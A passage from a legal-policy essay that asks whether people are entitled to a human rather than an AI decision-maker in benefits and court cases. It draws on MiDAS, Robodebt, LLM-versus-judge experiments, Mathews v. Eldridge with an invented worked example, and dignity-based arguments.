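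In the federal lawsuit *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, people the agency had accused described the causes. When an employer's records did not match a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. Anyone who did not answer within ten days could be found guilty of fraud automatically. The claimants also alleged that MiDAS spread earnings evenly across three months, so someone who worked for one month and was unemployed for two would appear to have hidden wages during the weeks without work. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, and the state collected it from wages and tax refunds.

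In 2019 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit allowed the due process claims against agency officials to go forward, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Three years later, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek money from the state for violating the due process guarantee in Michigan's constitution. The state agreed to pay $20 million to settle that case. Both cases concerned the taking of property without proper notice or a chance to respond, and neither court held that a human must decide whether someone committed fraud.

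Michigan's system failed partly because its rule was bad. A mismatch in records and an unanswered message are poor evidence that anyone lied. The notices also did not reach many of the people concerned, so their side of the story never entered the data. A person who phoned the claimants could have fixed both problems in many cases. But a person who followed an instruction to treat silence as fraud would have made the same mistake as the software.

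### Australia's Robodebt scheme

In Australia the fault lay more clearly in the rule. From 2015 the government compared what welfare recipients had reported earning with their tax records, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on a person's income in each two-week period, but the tax records gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread each total evenly across the two-week periods it covered. A person who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year. The government would demand repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

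When approving a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law.

The software did the division correctly, and the tax totals were usually accurate. A civil servant doing the same division by hand would have produced the same unlawful debts. But before Robodebt, staff had usually tried to get pay records from employers and used averages only as a last resort. Automation removed the people who gathered this evidence. It also made weak claims easy to send out by the hundred thousand, and a single system repeated the same mistake in every case.

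Human review did find the problem in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using averages against other people for more than two years. Review worked for those who appealed to the tribunal, while everyone else kept receiving the letters. Huq's preference for fixing whole systems looks sensible here, though an individual appeal showed what needed fixing.

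It is fairer to compare these failures with the record of real agency staff, who also make mistakes. Civil servants are supposed to decide food assistance cases, yet according to Ho and colleagues, American agencies handled nearly half of all denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. That figure includes people who were correctly refused but badly informed, so it is not directly comparable with the error rate for MiDAS.

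### Language models in the judge's seat

Unlike MiDAS and Robodebt, language models can read a letter of complaint, and researchers have begun to compare them directly with judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a test that 31 U.S. federal judges had already taken, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's ruling either followed precedent or departed from it.

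Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Sympathy influenced the judges, and precedent did not have the same effect on them. Law students who had taken the test behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers an April 2026 lecture in which Posner discussed a second experiment. The participants had to determine which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. Judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

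Another experiment, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), compared the sentences that 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' did. They were also closer to the judges' average than a typical judge's sentence was, which the researchers take as a sign that models can sentence more accurately.

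The last step is doubtful. Judges differ a lot from one another, so many are bound to be far from their average. A program that gave every defendant roughly the average sentence would do very well on this test, even if it ignored most of the file. And if judges as a group punish a crime too harshly, a program that matches their average will be too harsh too.

Models have done worse when they had to write a full ruling. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. The models scored between 70 and 74 percent on the multiple-choice questions, where examiners expected more than 90 percent. Giving GPT-4.1 relevant legal materials raised its accuracy to as much as 88.4 percent. But the best written ruling, also by GPT-4.1, received 37 points out of 100,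 and the judges who marked it found serious errors of legal logic and procedure. These models are now well behind the best available, so their scores are weak evidence of what a model could do today. Still, how much worse they did on the written ruling is a good reason to test models on the whole job.

A model's decision may also depend on how well each side argues. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin gave models a summary of a legal issue and an argument from each side, using a method set out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision* (2026). According to Scottish Legal News' *Study*, the quality of the arguments could significantly influence every major model they tested. Judges are supposed to respond to good arguments too, but a model might reward polish, and a claimant without a lawyer could then lose a case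 she should win under the law. If so, Huq's concern that wealth affects who succeeds on appeal would apply to the model as much as to the human reviewer.

All of these experiments used written cases in which someone had already settled what the file contained. Catherine Taylor's problem was that the file was wrong, and none of the experiments tested whether a model would detect such an error.

### Following the law and deciding correctly

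When a rule gives only one right answer, following it consistently is the same as deciding correctly. The second experiment that Posner described is close to this, so the judges who departed from the rule were making mistakes. Many benefits decisions are similar. If a program covers households with income below a certain amount, an official should not change that amount because an applicant tells a moving story.

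Other laws require the decision-maker to use judgment. Suppose an agency may accept a late appeal if the claimant had good cause, and it uses a model that counts being in hospital as good cause but not caring for a dying parent. The model applies this rule consistently, so it may be wrong about every claimant who was caring for a dying parent. If it is, an official who hesitates and accepts some of those appeals is less consistent but gets more of them right.

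The war crimes experiment is harder to interpret. A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the result shows either that the judges are fallible or that they have superior wisdom. Under the formal law, a defendant's likability should not have affected the appeal, so the judges were wrong. Posner is less sure that this counts against them. In his lecture, he pointed out that law students also apply rules rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

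Posner's question is a good one, but departing from a rule is wise only if the judge is responding to something that ought to matter. In Virginia, judges could reject a scoring tool's advice about which offenders to keep out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges did so, and that Black defendants received longer sentences as a result. The disagreements in Harris County also seem to reflect differences between magistrates more than differences between defendants. An experiment that measures only consistency cannot show whether a judge departed from a rule because of something relevant it left out or because of a bad mood.

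In some cases the law permits either result, so neither a judge nor a machine can be wrong, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Posner still wants a person to decide such close cases, "so we can argue about it", but that preference has to be justified by something other than error rates.

### Whether reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Many governments deal with the risk of machine error by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, partly because of automation bias. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt bad software, since an agency can point to the human overseer when people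 object and blame that person when something goes wrong.

Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm for a decision, that doing so is appropriate, and to produce evidence that its reviewers can actually oversee the algorithm. The public would then have a chance to examine and reject the plan. This would rule out the common practice of adding human sign-off to a system and assuming that it helps.

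Laboratory evidence partly supports Green. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict reoffending. Participants who saw an algorithm's advice did better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. In a different experiment that year, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. If anything, they deferred to it too little, ignoring advice that would have helped them.

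Judges seem to behave similarly. In the first randomized trial of a risk tool in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. In Virginia the scoring tool's influence declined over time, although automation bias might have been expected to increase it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not show that judges rely too heavily on these tools.

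That is reassuring about judges, who are independent and used to disagreeing with people. It is weaker evidence about a benefits worker with a hundred files and a deadline. The tools in these studies also produced only a score or a short recommendation, whereas a language model can produce several pages of confident explanation, which may be harder to reject. Green's conclusion could also be right even if automation bias is not the main reason. In the randomized trial, judges often rejected the tool's advice, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

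An agency might use a second language model as the reviewer. The Polish researchers tested something like this in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, where they had a model grade the exam answers. They found that the model gave too much credit for style and length, and sometimes rated rulings with fatal flaws as close to passing. Newer models may grade better, but an agency would have to test that before relying on one.

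Some human reviewers improve on an algorithm's decisions. In a 2023 working paper, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10 percent did better. The researchers then collected information from case reports that the algorithm had not used. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, this information helped to predict what the better judges did. Those judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, or people whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will misbehave before trial.

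The study covered only 62 judges, so the explanation is tentative. But it fits Taylor's case, in which the counselor had information beyond the report. A reviewer who gets only the machine's conclusion and the same file it used has much less information.

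## How does the Mathews v. Eldridge test apply?

The *Mathews* balancing test gives so much weight to the risk of mistakes that evidence about human and machine errors could decide whether a claimant gets a human decision-maker. The test comes from a dispute in which people had made every decision and the claimant wanted an earlier hearing.

### George Eldridge's disability benefits

George Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in 1968 because of chronic anxiety and a strained back, and was later found to have diabetes. Justice Powell's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) describes how he lost them. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that his condition had not improved. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that his disability seemed to have ended. According to the letter,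 his diabetes was under control, his back did not severely restrict him, and his emotional problems no longer ruled out all work. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to show he was disabled. The agency stuck to its decision, the Social Security Administration accepted it, and his payments stopped after July.

Eldridge could have asked the state agency to reconsider, then gone to a hearing before an administrative law judge, and finally to court. If he had won at any stage, the government would have paid him the benefits he had missed. But the hearing came only after the payments stopped, and its decision came more than a year after the cutoff. Eldridge skipped these steps and sued, arguing that *Goldberg v. Kelly* entitled him to a hearing first. Two lower courts agreed with him.

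The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to two. Powell wrote that courts deciding how much procedure is due should consider:

- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk of an erroneous deprivation (taking from someone a benefit, liberty or property to which the law entitles that person) under the current procedures, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards
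- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would require

Powell thought Eldridge had less at stake than the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*, because disability benefits do not depend on poverty. A disabled worker might have savings or a spouse's wages, and could apply for other government help. Powell conceded that the hardship might still be significant. According to figures before the Court, half of disabled workers' families had less than $940 in cash, stocks and bonds in 1965. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, called it speculative to assume the loss would be limited. He pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

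On the risk of error, Powell reasoned that disability cases depend mostly on written reports by doctors who have examined the worker, while welfare cases more often depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. Eldridge had also received the agency's tentative reasons and a chance to answer them before his payments stopped. Powell concluded that a hearing at that point would add little. It would also be expensive, because the government would have to hold more hearings and keep paying ineligible people while they waited. He warned that deserving recipients might ultimately bear this cost.

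Groups supporting Eldridge argued that the system was unreliable because officials reversed 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration decisions. Powell answered that a fair measure had to include everyone who had lost benefits, whether or not they appealed. On that basis the reversal rate was 12.2 percent. About three-quarters of those reversals came at the reconsideration stage, where the median wait was only two months, and without them the rate fell to 3.3 percent. Powell put little trust in any of these figures, because claimants could submit new evidence at every stage, so a reversal did not necessarily mean that the first official had misjudged the file. Between 30 and 40 percent of appealed cases in 1973 involved a new medical examination.

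### Applying the test to a demand for a human

The private interest helps determine how much protection someone should have, but not whether that protection should be a human decision-maker, because a person who loses food benefits goes just as hungry whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. Someone with nothing else to live on has a stronger claim to safeguards than someone disputing a parking fine. But serious consequences are also a reason to want the more accurate decision-maker, so if the machine makes fewer mistakes, the seriousness of the loss is a reason not to replace it with a person.

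The outcome of most demands for a human decision-maker will therefore depend on the risk of error. Powell wrote that procedural rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a claimant cannot win just by describing one terrible mistake that a person would have noticed. Huq reads the Supreme Court's wider case law the same way. Even in death penalty cases, the Court has avoided recognizing a personal right to a correct result and has treated accuracy as a quality of the whole system.

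Powell's trust in written evidence also helps an agency that wants to use software. If written medical reports are good enough for an official who never meets the claimant, the claimant will find it hard to object that a large language model has read only the reports. The model could also send a tentative decision with reasons and invite a reply, as the state agency did with Eldridge. Claimants have a better argument when the case depends on someone's honesty, because Powell distinguished *Goldberg* partly on that ground. They would still need evidence that an official judges honesty better than the model does.

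The government's interest also usually favors the machine. Having officials decide every case is expensive and can be slow. Ho and colleagues report that during the pandemic, state unemployment agencies faced up to 33 times their normal number of claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but staffing grew by only 42 percent. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants across the country waited over a month for their money. Late payments harm unemployed workers too, so speed is partly a private interest. Powell also told courts to give substantial weight to administrators' good-faith judgment that their procedures are fair.

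*Mathews* does not establish, though, that government may remove people from the process entirely. Powell repeated that government must offer some form of hearing before finally depriving someone of property. Eldridge could still have a hearing before an administrative law judge, followed by review in court, and Powell cited both as reasons to defer to the agency. If an agency also replaced the administrative law judge with software, it would have to persuade a court that a hearing conducted by software still counts as a hearing, a question Powell had no reason to consider in 1976.

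### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an agency can choose among several ways of deciding whose benefits to end, and each would produce 10,000 terminations a year. Officials working alone would get 800 wrong, at a cost of $200 a case. A machine would get 600 wrong.

The agency could add human review on request, at $400 per review. Suppose that 30 percent of the people whom the machine wrongly cut off ask for review, and 70 percent of them succeed. Then 180 people ask and 126 get their benefits back, which leaves 474 wrongful terminations. Some of the 9,400 people whom the machine correctly cut off will also ask for review. If 5 percent ask and 10 percent of those succeed, reviewers hear another 470 cases and reverse 47 correct terminations. The 650 reviews cost $260,000.

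Instead of offering review, the agency could pay for audits that find and fix faults in the software. Suppose the audits would reduce the machine's errors to 450.

| Design | Wrong terminations that remain | Correct terminations reversed | Cost of officials' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 800 | 0 | $2,000,000 |
| Machine alone | 600 | 0 | $0 |
| Machine with human review, 30% of the wronged appeal | 474 | 47 | $260,000 |
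| Machine improved by audits, no review | 450 | 0 | $0, plus the cost of the audits |
| Machine with human review, 60% of the wronged appeal | 348 | 47 | $332,000 |

If 30 percent of the people wrongly cut off appeal, the audited machine leaves the fewest errors of any design in the table. If 60 percent appeal, human review leaves the fewest, at 348. The two designs leave the same number of errors when about 36 percent appeal, or about 47 percent if each mistaken reversal also counts as an error. The comparison is slightly unfair to the officials working alone, because nobody reviews their decisions. If their decisions had the same review and 30 percent of the people they wrongly cut off appealed, their errors would fall from 800 to 632, which is still more than the machine makes without review.

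Powell did not turn his test into a formula, but its logic resembles a simple one. Let p be the chance of a wrong termination without the safeguard, q the chance with it, H the harm that a wrong termination does, and C the cost of the safeguard per termination. The safeguard is worth having if:

(p − q) × H > C

At the 30 percent appeal rate, human review reduces the chance of a wrong termination from 6 percent to 4.74 percent and costs $26 for each termination the agency issues. Leaving aside the money that goes to people who win by mistake, the review is worthwhile if a wrong termination does more than about $2,060 of harm. Losing disability benefits for a year would usually do far more harm than that. But replacing the machine with officials would not be justified under the formula, however serious the harm was, because officials make more mistakes in this example, which makes p − q negative.

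So *Mathews* can support a right to human review even when it does not support a right to have a human decide first. In the example, the strength of that support depends heavily on how many wronged people appeal. Even a reviewer who decided every appeal correctly would leave 420 errors if only 30 percent of wronged people appealed. Getting 60 percent of them to appeal to the original, imperfect reviewer would do more good.

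There are reasons to expect low appeal rates. *Adaptable Due Process* describes how conditions for welfare recipients have changed since *Goldberg*. More of them have jobs because of work requirements, so attending a hearing can mean missing work and perhaps risking the job. Cuts to legal aid have made them unlikely to have a lawyer, and agencies now end benefits through automated decisions that are hard to challenge. The article suggests that courts may therefore need to weigh the *Mathews* factors again, which would be consistent with Powell's treatment of due process as flexible. A court could, for instance, find that an appeals process is no longer adequate once a computer-generated form letter replaces a caseworker's explanation.

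An agency could also keep paying people until the review is over, as *Goldberg* required for welfare. People wrongly cut off would then not lose income while they waited, but people correctly cut off would also have a reason to appeal. Powell expected most recipients to use such an option. Suppose that half of the people the machine correctly cut off now appeal, along with 60 percent of those it wrongly cut off, and that the success rates stay the same. Reviewers would hear 5,060 cases, which would cost just over $2 million, and would reverse 470 correct terminations. Adding the 348 wrong terminations that would remain gives 818 mistakes, more than the officials made when they decided every case themselves.

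That total may be misleading, however, because a mistaken payment and a lost income are not equally bad. A court applying *Mathews* could reasonably accept several mistaken payments to prevent one family from losing its home. But it would have to decide how much worse the lost income is, and Powell's opinion gives little guidance on that.

The example also shows how both kinds of reversal rate disputed in *Mathews* can mislead. At the 30 percent appeal rate, reviewers reverse 173 of the 650 decisions they see, which is 27 percent of those decisions but only 1.7 percent of all terminations. The machine's actual error rate is 6 percent. The first kind of rate, which Eldridge's supporters used, can therefore greatly exaggerate the number of errors, and the second, which Powell preferred, can greatly understate it. Powell's 3.3 percent in effect treated every decision that was not appealed as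 correct. A court that relied on such a figure might think a system accurate partly because its decisions were so hard to appeal.

### Mashaw and Citron on what the test misses

The law professor Jerry Mashaw criticized the decision the year it came out. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* (1976), he argued that the Court had focused on technique when it should have asked which values due process protects. In a passage that Huq quotes, Mashaw wrote that the Court "views the sole purpose of procedural protections as enhancing accuracy".

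The worked example has the same limitation. Its table lists only errors and costs. It does not account for whether a claimant would accept a slightly higher risk of error to have a person listen to her, whether she understood the decision, or whether she felt taken seriously.

Mashaw's criticism is mostly fair. Powell did say that the essence of due process is notice of the case against you and an opportunity to meet it, and he counted society's assurance that an action is just among the benefits of a safeguard. But when he considered whether Eldridge should have a hearing, he asked whether it would prevent mistakes. A court could try to count a claimant's wish for a human judge as part of the private interest, but Powell's account of that interest makes this difficult. He wrote that Eldridge's "sole interest" was in receiving his income without interruption until the final decision. Mashaw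 later explored a theory of due process based on dignity, which would better support a claimant who wants a human judge.

Another criticism applies even if accuracy is all that matters. Citron argues that courts applying *Mathews* are badly placed to weigh the high, one-time cost of working out how a computer system reasons against the cumulative benefit of correcting many wrong decisions. Suppose a claimant with $6,000 of benefits at stake asks the agency to pay an expert $60,000 to examine its software. A court that looked only at her case would refuse, since the examination costs ten times what she could lose. But if the expert found a fault that caused 150 of the 600 wrong terminations each year, the examination would cost $400 per victim in the first year, and that average would fall each year as the correction helped more people.

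Citron adds that the refusal would damage the hearing itself. Hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right, and an expert who could explain how the system reached its decision might persuade them otherwise. Without one, the claimant may have nothing useful to say at her hearing. Even an expert would have struggled in Colorado and Texas, where the automated benefits systems kept no record of the facts and legal rules behind each step of a decision.

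This problem may have less to do with the test than with how claimants bring their cases. Powell estimated the cost of hearings across the entire disability program rather than for Eldridge alone. A consistent court would also count the benefits of a safeguard across the program. A class action, in which one lawsuit covers everyone in the same position, would make this easier. Testing is also cheaper than it was in 2008, at least for some systems. An auditor can give a language model thousands of files, change one fact at a time, and see which changes alter the result. But someone still has to pay for the first test, and a person who has just lost her benefits is in a poor position to do so.

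Citron proposes making quality control partly "inquisitorial", meaning officials would look for faults in the system themselves instead of waiting for each claimant to prove one. More recent proposals also focus on the system, and some would make a human decision-maker less necessary.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

Huq tentatively suggests that people might be better off with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which they could enforce in court. At a minimum, the machine should not rely on flawed training data and should meet common industry standards of performance. Huq leaves for later work what else due process, privacy and equality would require. The right is meant to give agencies a reason to correct their systems, many of which Huq considers highly flawed, without returning to human officials, who are also flawed.

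The word "calibrated" has a narrower meaning in statistics than in Huq's standard. If a statistically calibrated system says of 100 people that each has an 80 percent chance of being ineligible, about 80 of them will be ineligible. An agency that cut off all 100 would be wrong about the other 20, even though the system was working as it should. No realistic standard, including Huq's, would eliminate errors.

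If the audited machine in the worked example meets Huq's standard, the 450 people it wrongly cut off have no claim under the new right, because they received a well-calibrated machine decision. If the machine falls short, one of them could sue and perhaps force the agency to improve it. She would need test results and training data, which agencies and their suppliers have sometimes tried to keep secret. Winning might also help future claimants more than it helped her, unless the court ordered the agency to reconsider old cases.

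Huq's standard also needs updating for language models. What counts as flawed training data is fairly clear for a tool trained only on an agency's past cases, but much less clear for a model trained on vast amounts of general text, some of which is certainly false. For such a model, a court would do better to ask how accurately it decides the agency's actual cases.

### Evaluation as due process

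Ho and colleagues propose making that kind of testing a legal duty. They argue that *Mathews* already implies this duty, since an agency cannot weigh the risk of an erroneous deprivation without knowing whether people or software create the greater risk. In their view, an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it probably violates due process, the rule against arbitrary agency action, and the law on government purchasing.

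They support this with examples of what goes wrong without testing. New York City's chatbot wrongly told landlords that they could reject tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. An audit by Ho and colleagues also found weaknesses in the chatbots that state unemployment agencies offer to claimants. To show that testing is practical, they point to the Internal Revenue Service, which has long evaluated its telephone help line and kept doing so as it added automated assistance.

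Evaluation is a sensible policy, but *Mathews* may not require it. Powell did not make the Social Security Administration measure its error rate before he upheld its procedures. He inferred from the nature of medical evidence that they were reliable, and wrote that "bare statistics" rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness. In *Schweiker v. McClure*, the Court later put the burden on the patients to show that another level of review would reduce mistakes. A duty to evaluate would move that burden to the agency. There is a good argument for this, because only the agency has all the files, but it would change the law.

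A good evaluation would also avoid the trouble with reversal rates. The agency could take a random sample of its terminations, including those that nobody appealed, and have them carefully decided again. In the worked example, a sample of 500 from the original machine would contain about 30 errors, which would reveal the true rate of 6 percent. Someone has to determine the correct answer in each sampled case, so people would probably still help measure the system even if they no longer decided cases. The evaluation would also find some wronged people who had never complained, and the agency could restore their benefits.

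A claimant outside the sample would gain less. If the agency had never tested its software, she could sue on that ground, and a court might order it to test the software or stop using it until it had. If the agency had published test results, she could use them as evidence. A report showing that the system often misreads records from rural clinics would be very helpful to a claimant whose doctor works in one. But if the results were good, they would be evidence against her. Ho and colleagues want technology to assist civil servants, and they do not suggest that testing should replace people altogether. They describe the choice as how to combine human judgment with machine efficiency.

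### Caputo's case for AI in government

The most recent and most ambitious of these proposals is Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026). Caputo notes that federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", while the government has been cutting its expert staff. Caputo argues that administrative law has always struggled with a trade-off, because the expertise that makes agencies effective also makes them hard for courts, Congress and the public to understand. AI could ease this trade-off. Agencies could use it to process large numbers of claims, and the institutions that oversee them could use it to examine the results, at a much lower cost than employing experts to read everything.

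Caputo would change the law in three ways to make this safe:

- Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, recording its purpose, its test results, how they monitor it and which version they used.
- If an update changed a system so much that it was in effect applying a different rule, the agency would have to go through a new legal process.
- Courts would practice "deference to audit", which means checking that the agency has audited its system to set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to the agency's expertise.

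This partly answers Citron's objection about one-time costs. A single evaluation can support many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of cases. Caputo's dossier would also preserve the kind of record that was missing in Colorado and Texas, at least for the system as a whole.

A wrongly treated person would have more evidence for a challenge than she has now. She could find out which version of the system decided her case and what its known weaknesses were. She might also show that the agency had changed it without the required process. But deference to the audit could work against her if the audit was sound. Suppose it finds that 95.5 percent of terminations are correct, as they are for the improved machine in the worked example. That is a good reason to trust the system in general, but a judge can't tell from it whether this claimant is among the other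 4.5 percent. Someone or something has to look at her file again to find out.

An agency can use both audits and appeals. If it audited the machine and also offered human review on the same terms as before, about 356 wrong terminations would remain if 30 percent of those wrongly terminated appealed, and 261 if 60 percent did. Both figures are lower than those for the same machine with only audits or only review. Audits are good at finding faults that affect thousands of people, while an appeal can bring out an unrecorded fact about one person.

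Even then, *Mathews* would not necessarily require the reviewer to be human. Suppose the agency built a second machine that accepted new evidence and corrected 80 percent of the wrong terminations it reviewed, compared with 70 percent for human reviewers. The agency would have to show that the second machine did not tend to make the same mistakes as the first and did not reverse more correct decisions than human reviewers did. If it could, a court that considered only errors and costs would have no reason to require a human reviewer.

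## Does respect for human dignity require a human judge?

Some people would want a human judge even if machines made fewer mistakes. They often appeal to a dignitary interest, which is an interest in being treated with respect in the procedure, whatever its outcome.

### A hearing that changes nothing

After criticizing *Mathews* for valuing only accuracy, Jerry Mashaw looked for a theory of due process based on dignity, which would consider how a procedure affects the self-respect of the people who go through it. In a passage that Huq quotes, Mashaw wrote that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the chance to do so "denies our self-worth". On this view, a hearing has value even if nothing said there affects the result. For example, Juan DeJesus, a welfare recipient in *Goldberg*, refused drug counseling. If the rules had required counseling for everyone whom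 a caseworker referred, he would have been bound to lose, but he would still have had a reason to tell somebody that he was not an addict.

The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan argues that people exercise moral responsibility as equal citizens by taking part in legal processes, and that the law's moral claim to their allegiance depends on this.

Neither argument establishes that the listener must be human. A language model could take a statement from DeJesus, reply to it and keep a record. The case for a human judge therefore needs the further premise that explaining yourself to a machine doesn't count, or counts for less. This is plausible, because justifying yourself usually means trying to get someone to think better of you, and it is doubtful that a program thinks anything of you.

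Huq uses existing law as a rough guide to how much participation matters for its own sake. His best candidate for a right to participate comes from the Sixth Amendment, which lets criminal defendants represent themselves even if it does them no good. But most defendants speak through lawyers, and those who represent themselves must follow formal rules that keep them at a distance from the judge. He concludes that the amendment protects a defendant's choice of representative, not personal participation.

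That is a reasonable account of who gets to speak, but a defendant who lets a lawyer speak for her may still care a great deal about who is listening. Huq also concedes in a footnote that he may not have a complete answer to Allan. He says only that he is not persuaded that a state's legitimacy depends on involving each person in its deliberations.

### Officials who humiliate people

Huq objects, more practically, that nobody has shown that people get more respect from an official than from a machine. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may decide someone's case in minutes, discuss their failings in public, or take a dislike to them. A machine's impersonal treatment might be easier to bear. Someone with a mental illness, for example, might rather upload medical records than describe the symptoms to a stranger.

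Polite officials can also run a system that treats people badly. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas 2024) discusses a study of American asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another admitted 88 percent. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese 2021) cites a similar range among Social Security judges in a single office, from under 10 percent to over 90 percent. Such disparities are hard to call respectful, even if every judge is courteous.

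A defender of human judges can answer that agencies should train their officials better and discipline the rude ones. The defender can add that if the right to a human decision lets people opt out of software, anyone who finds officials humiliating can waive it. Huq's point then counts against forcing everyone to see an official, but not against letting people choose one. The choice would have to be real, though. An agency that offered a machine decision tomorrow or a human one in six months would be pressing people to give up the right.

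Huq also complains that "dignity" and "autonomy" are ambiguous and overlap. This is a serious problem for a constitutional argument, since American due process has no developed doctrine of dignity like the one in German constitutional law. Anyone who relies on dignity has to say more precisely what a person can offer that a machine can't.

### A judge who could be the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, defend human judgment on the basis of democratic equality, because they expect arguments about outcomes to weaken as machines improve. Their ideal is role-reversibility, which means that the people who make decisions should be subject to such decisions themselves, so that judge and defendant could in principle change places. In their view, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A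 juror who convicts a neighbor of theft lives under the same law and could one day be the accused. The juror can think "there but for the grace of god", and the verdict becomes a form of self-rule. They regard the criminal jury as the clearest example of role-reversibility, though they concede that this was not the historical reason for having juries.

No test of accuracy can refute this argument, and most of Huq's replies do not weaken it. Even a hurried or hostile official could end up in the defendant's place. Preferring to deal with a machine does not make it a fellow citizen. And because self-rule matters to the public as well as to the defendant, it is not obvious that a defendant could waive it.

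However, role-reversibility does not make decisions good. C. B. Russell, the Kentucky coal miner, was about as close to an ordinary citizen as a judge can be, and he still gave Lonnie North an unlawful sentence. Many well-qualified judges will also never face the decisions they make. Immigration judges, for example, are U.S. citizens, so the government cannot deport them. A defender of the theory can reply that an immigration judge could have been born in another country and faced deportation, whereas a program could not. This answers the objection but weakens the theory, because a judge will probably worry less about a fate she might have had than about one she might have next year.

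Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversibility serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. One such end might be to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never accept themselves. A legislature could instead limit the penalties software may impose, and auditors could check that it stays within the limits. This reply succeeds unless citizens judging one another is valuable in itself, and anyone who thinks it is has to explain why it is valuable enough to justify more mistakes.

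Automation may even promote equality. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that it can reduce domination and hierarchy by removing the need for officials' discretion. A welfare recipient who has to stay on good terms with a caseworker is not really the caseworker's equal. But somebody still controls the software, and an agency head who can change it may have more power than a thousand caseworkers did.

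Even if role-reversibility is a good reason to keep juries, it is harder to apply to the cases agencies are most likely to automate. Few people think of a disability examiner as a fellow citizen exercising self-rule. Agencies hire examiners for their expertise, and a court would need a separate argument for treating them like jurors.

### Someone who answers for the decision

The philosopher Tasioulas starts from the rule of law, which requires officials to apply the laws they have announced. He thinks this matters mainly because it respects people's rational autonomy, their capacity to step back from their impulses, weigh reasons and decide what to do. He compares judges to the doctors in Plato's *Laws*. The slave doctor prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing. The free doctor makes the patient a partner in the cure by learning from them, explaining the illness and getting their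 consent before treating it.

Tasioulas thinks AI judges resemble the slave doctor, partly because he doubts they can give the right kind of reasons. He also thinks they lack what he calls answerability. A human judge commits herself to following the law and to the view that the law requires her ruling, so she can take responsibility for that ruling. The losing side can value this even if they think she is badly wrong. In his view, a program cannot make such a commitment because it cannot step back and ask whether the legal system deserves its loyalty.

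Tasioulas mentions the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge even though they knew the human might make more errors. Dhami herself would choose the algorithm. Tasioulas agrees with the offenders at least in thinking that their preference reflects something valuable.

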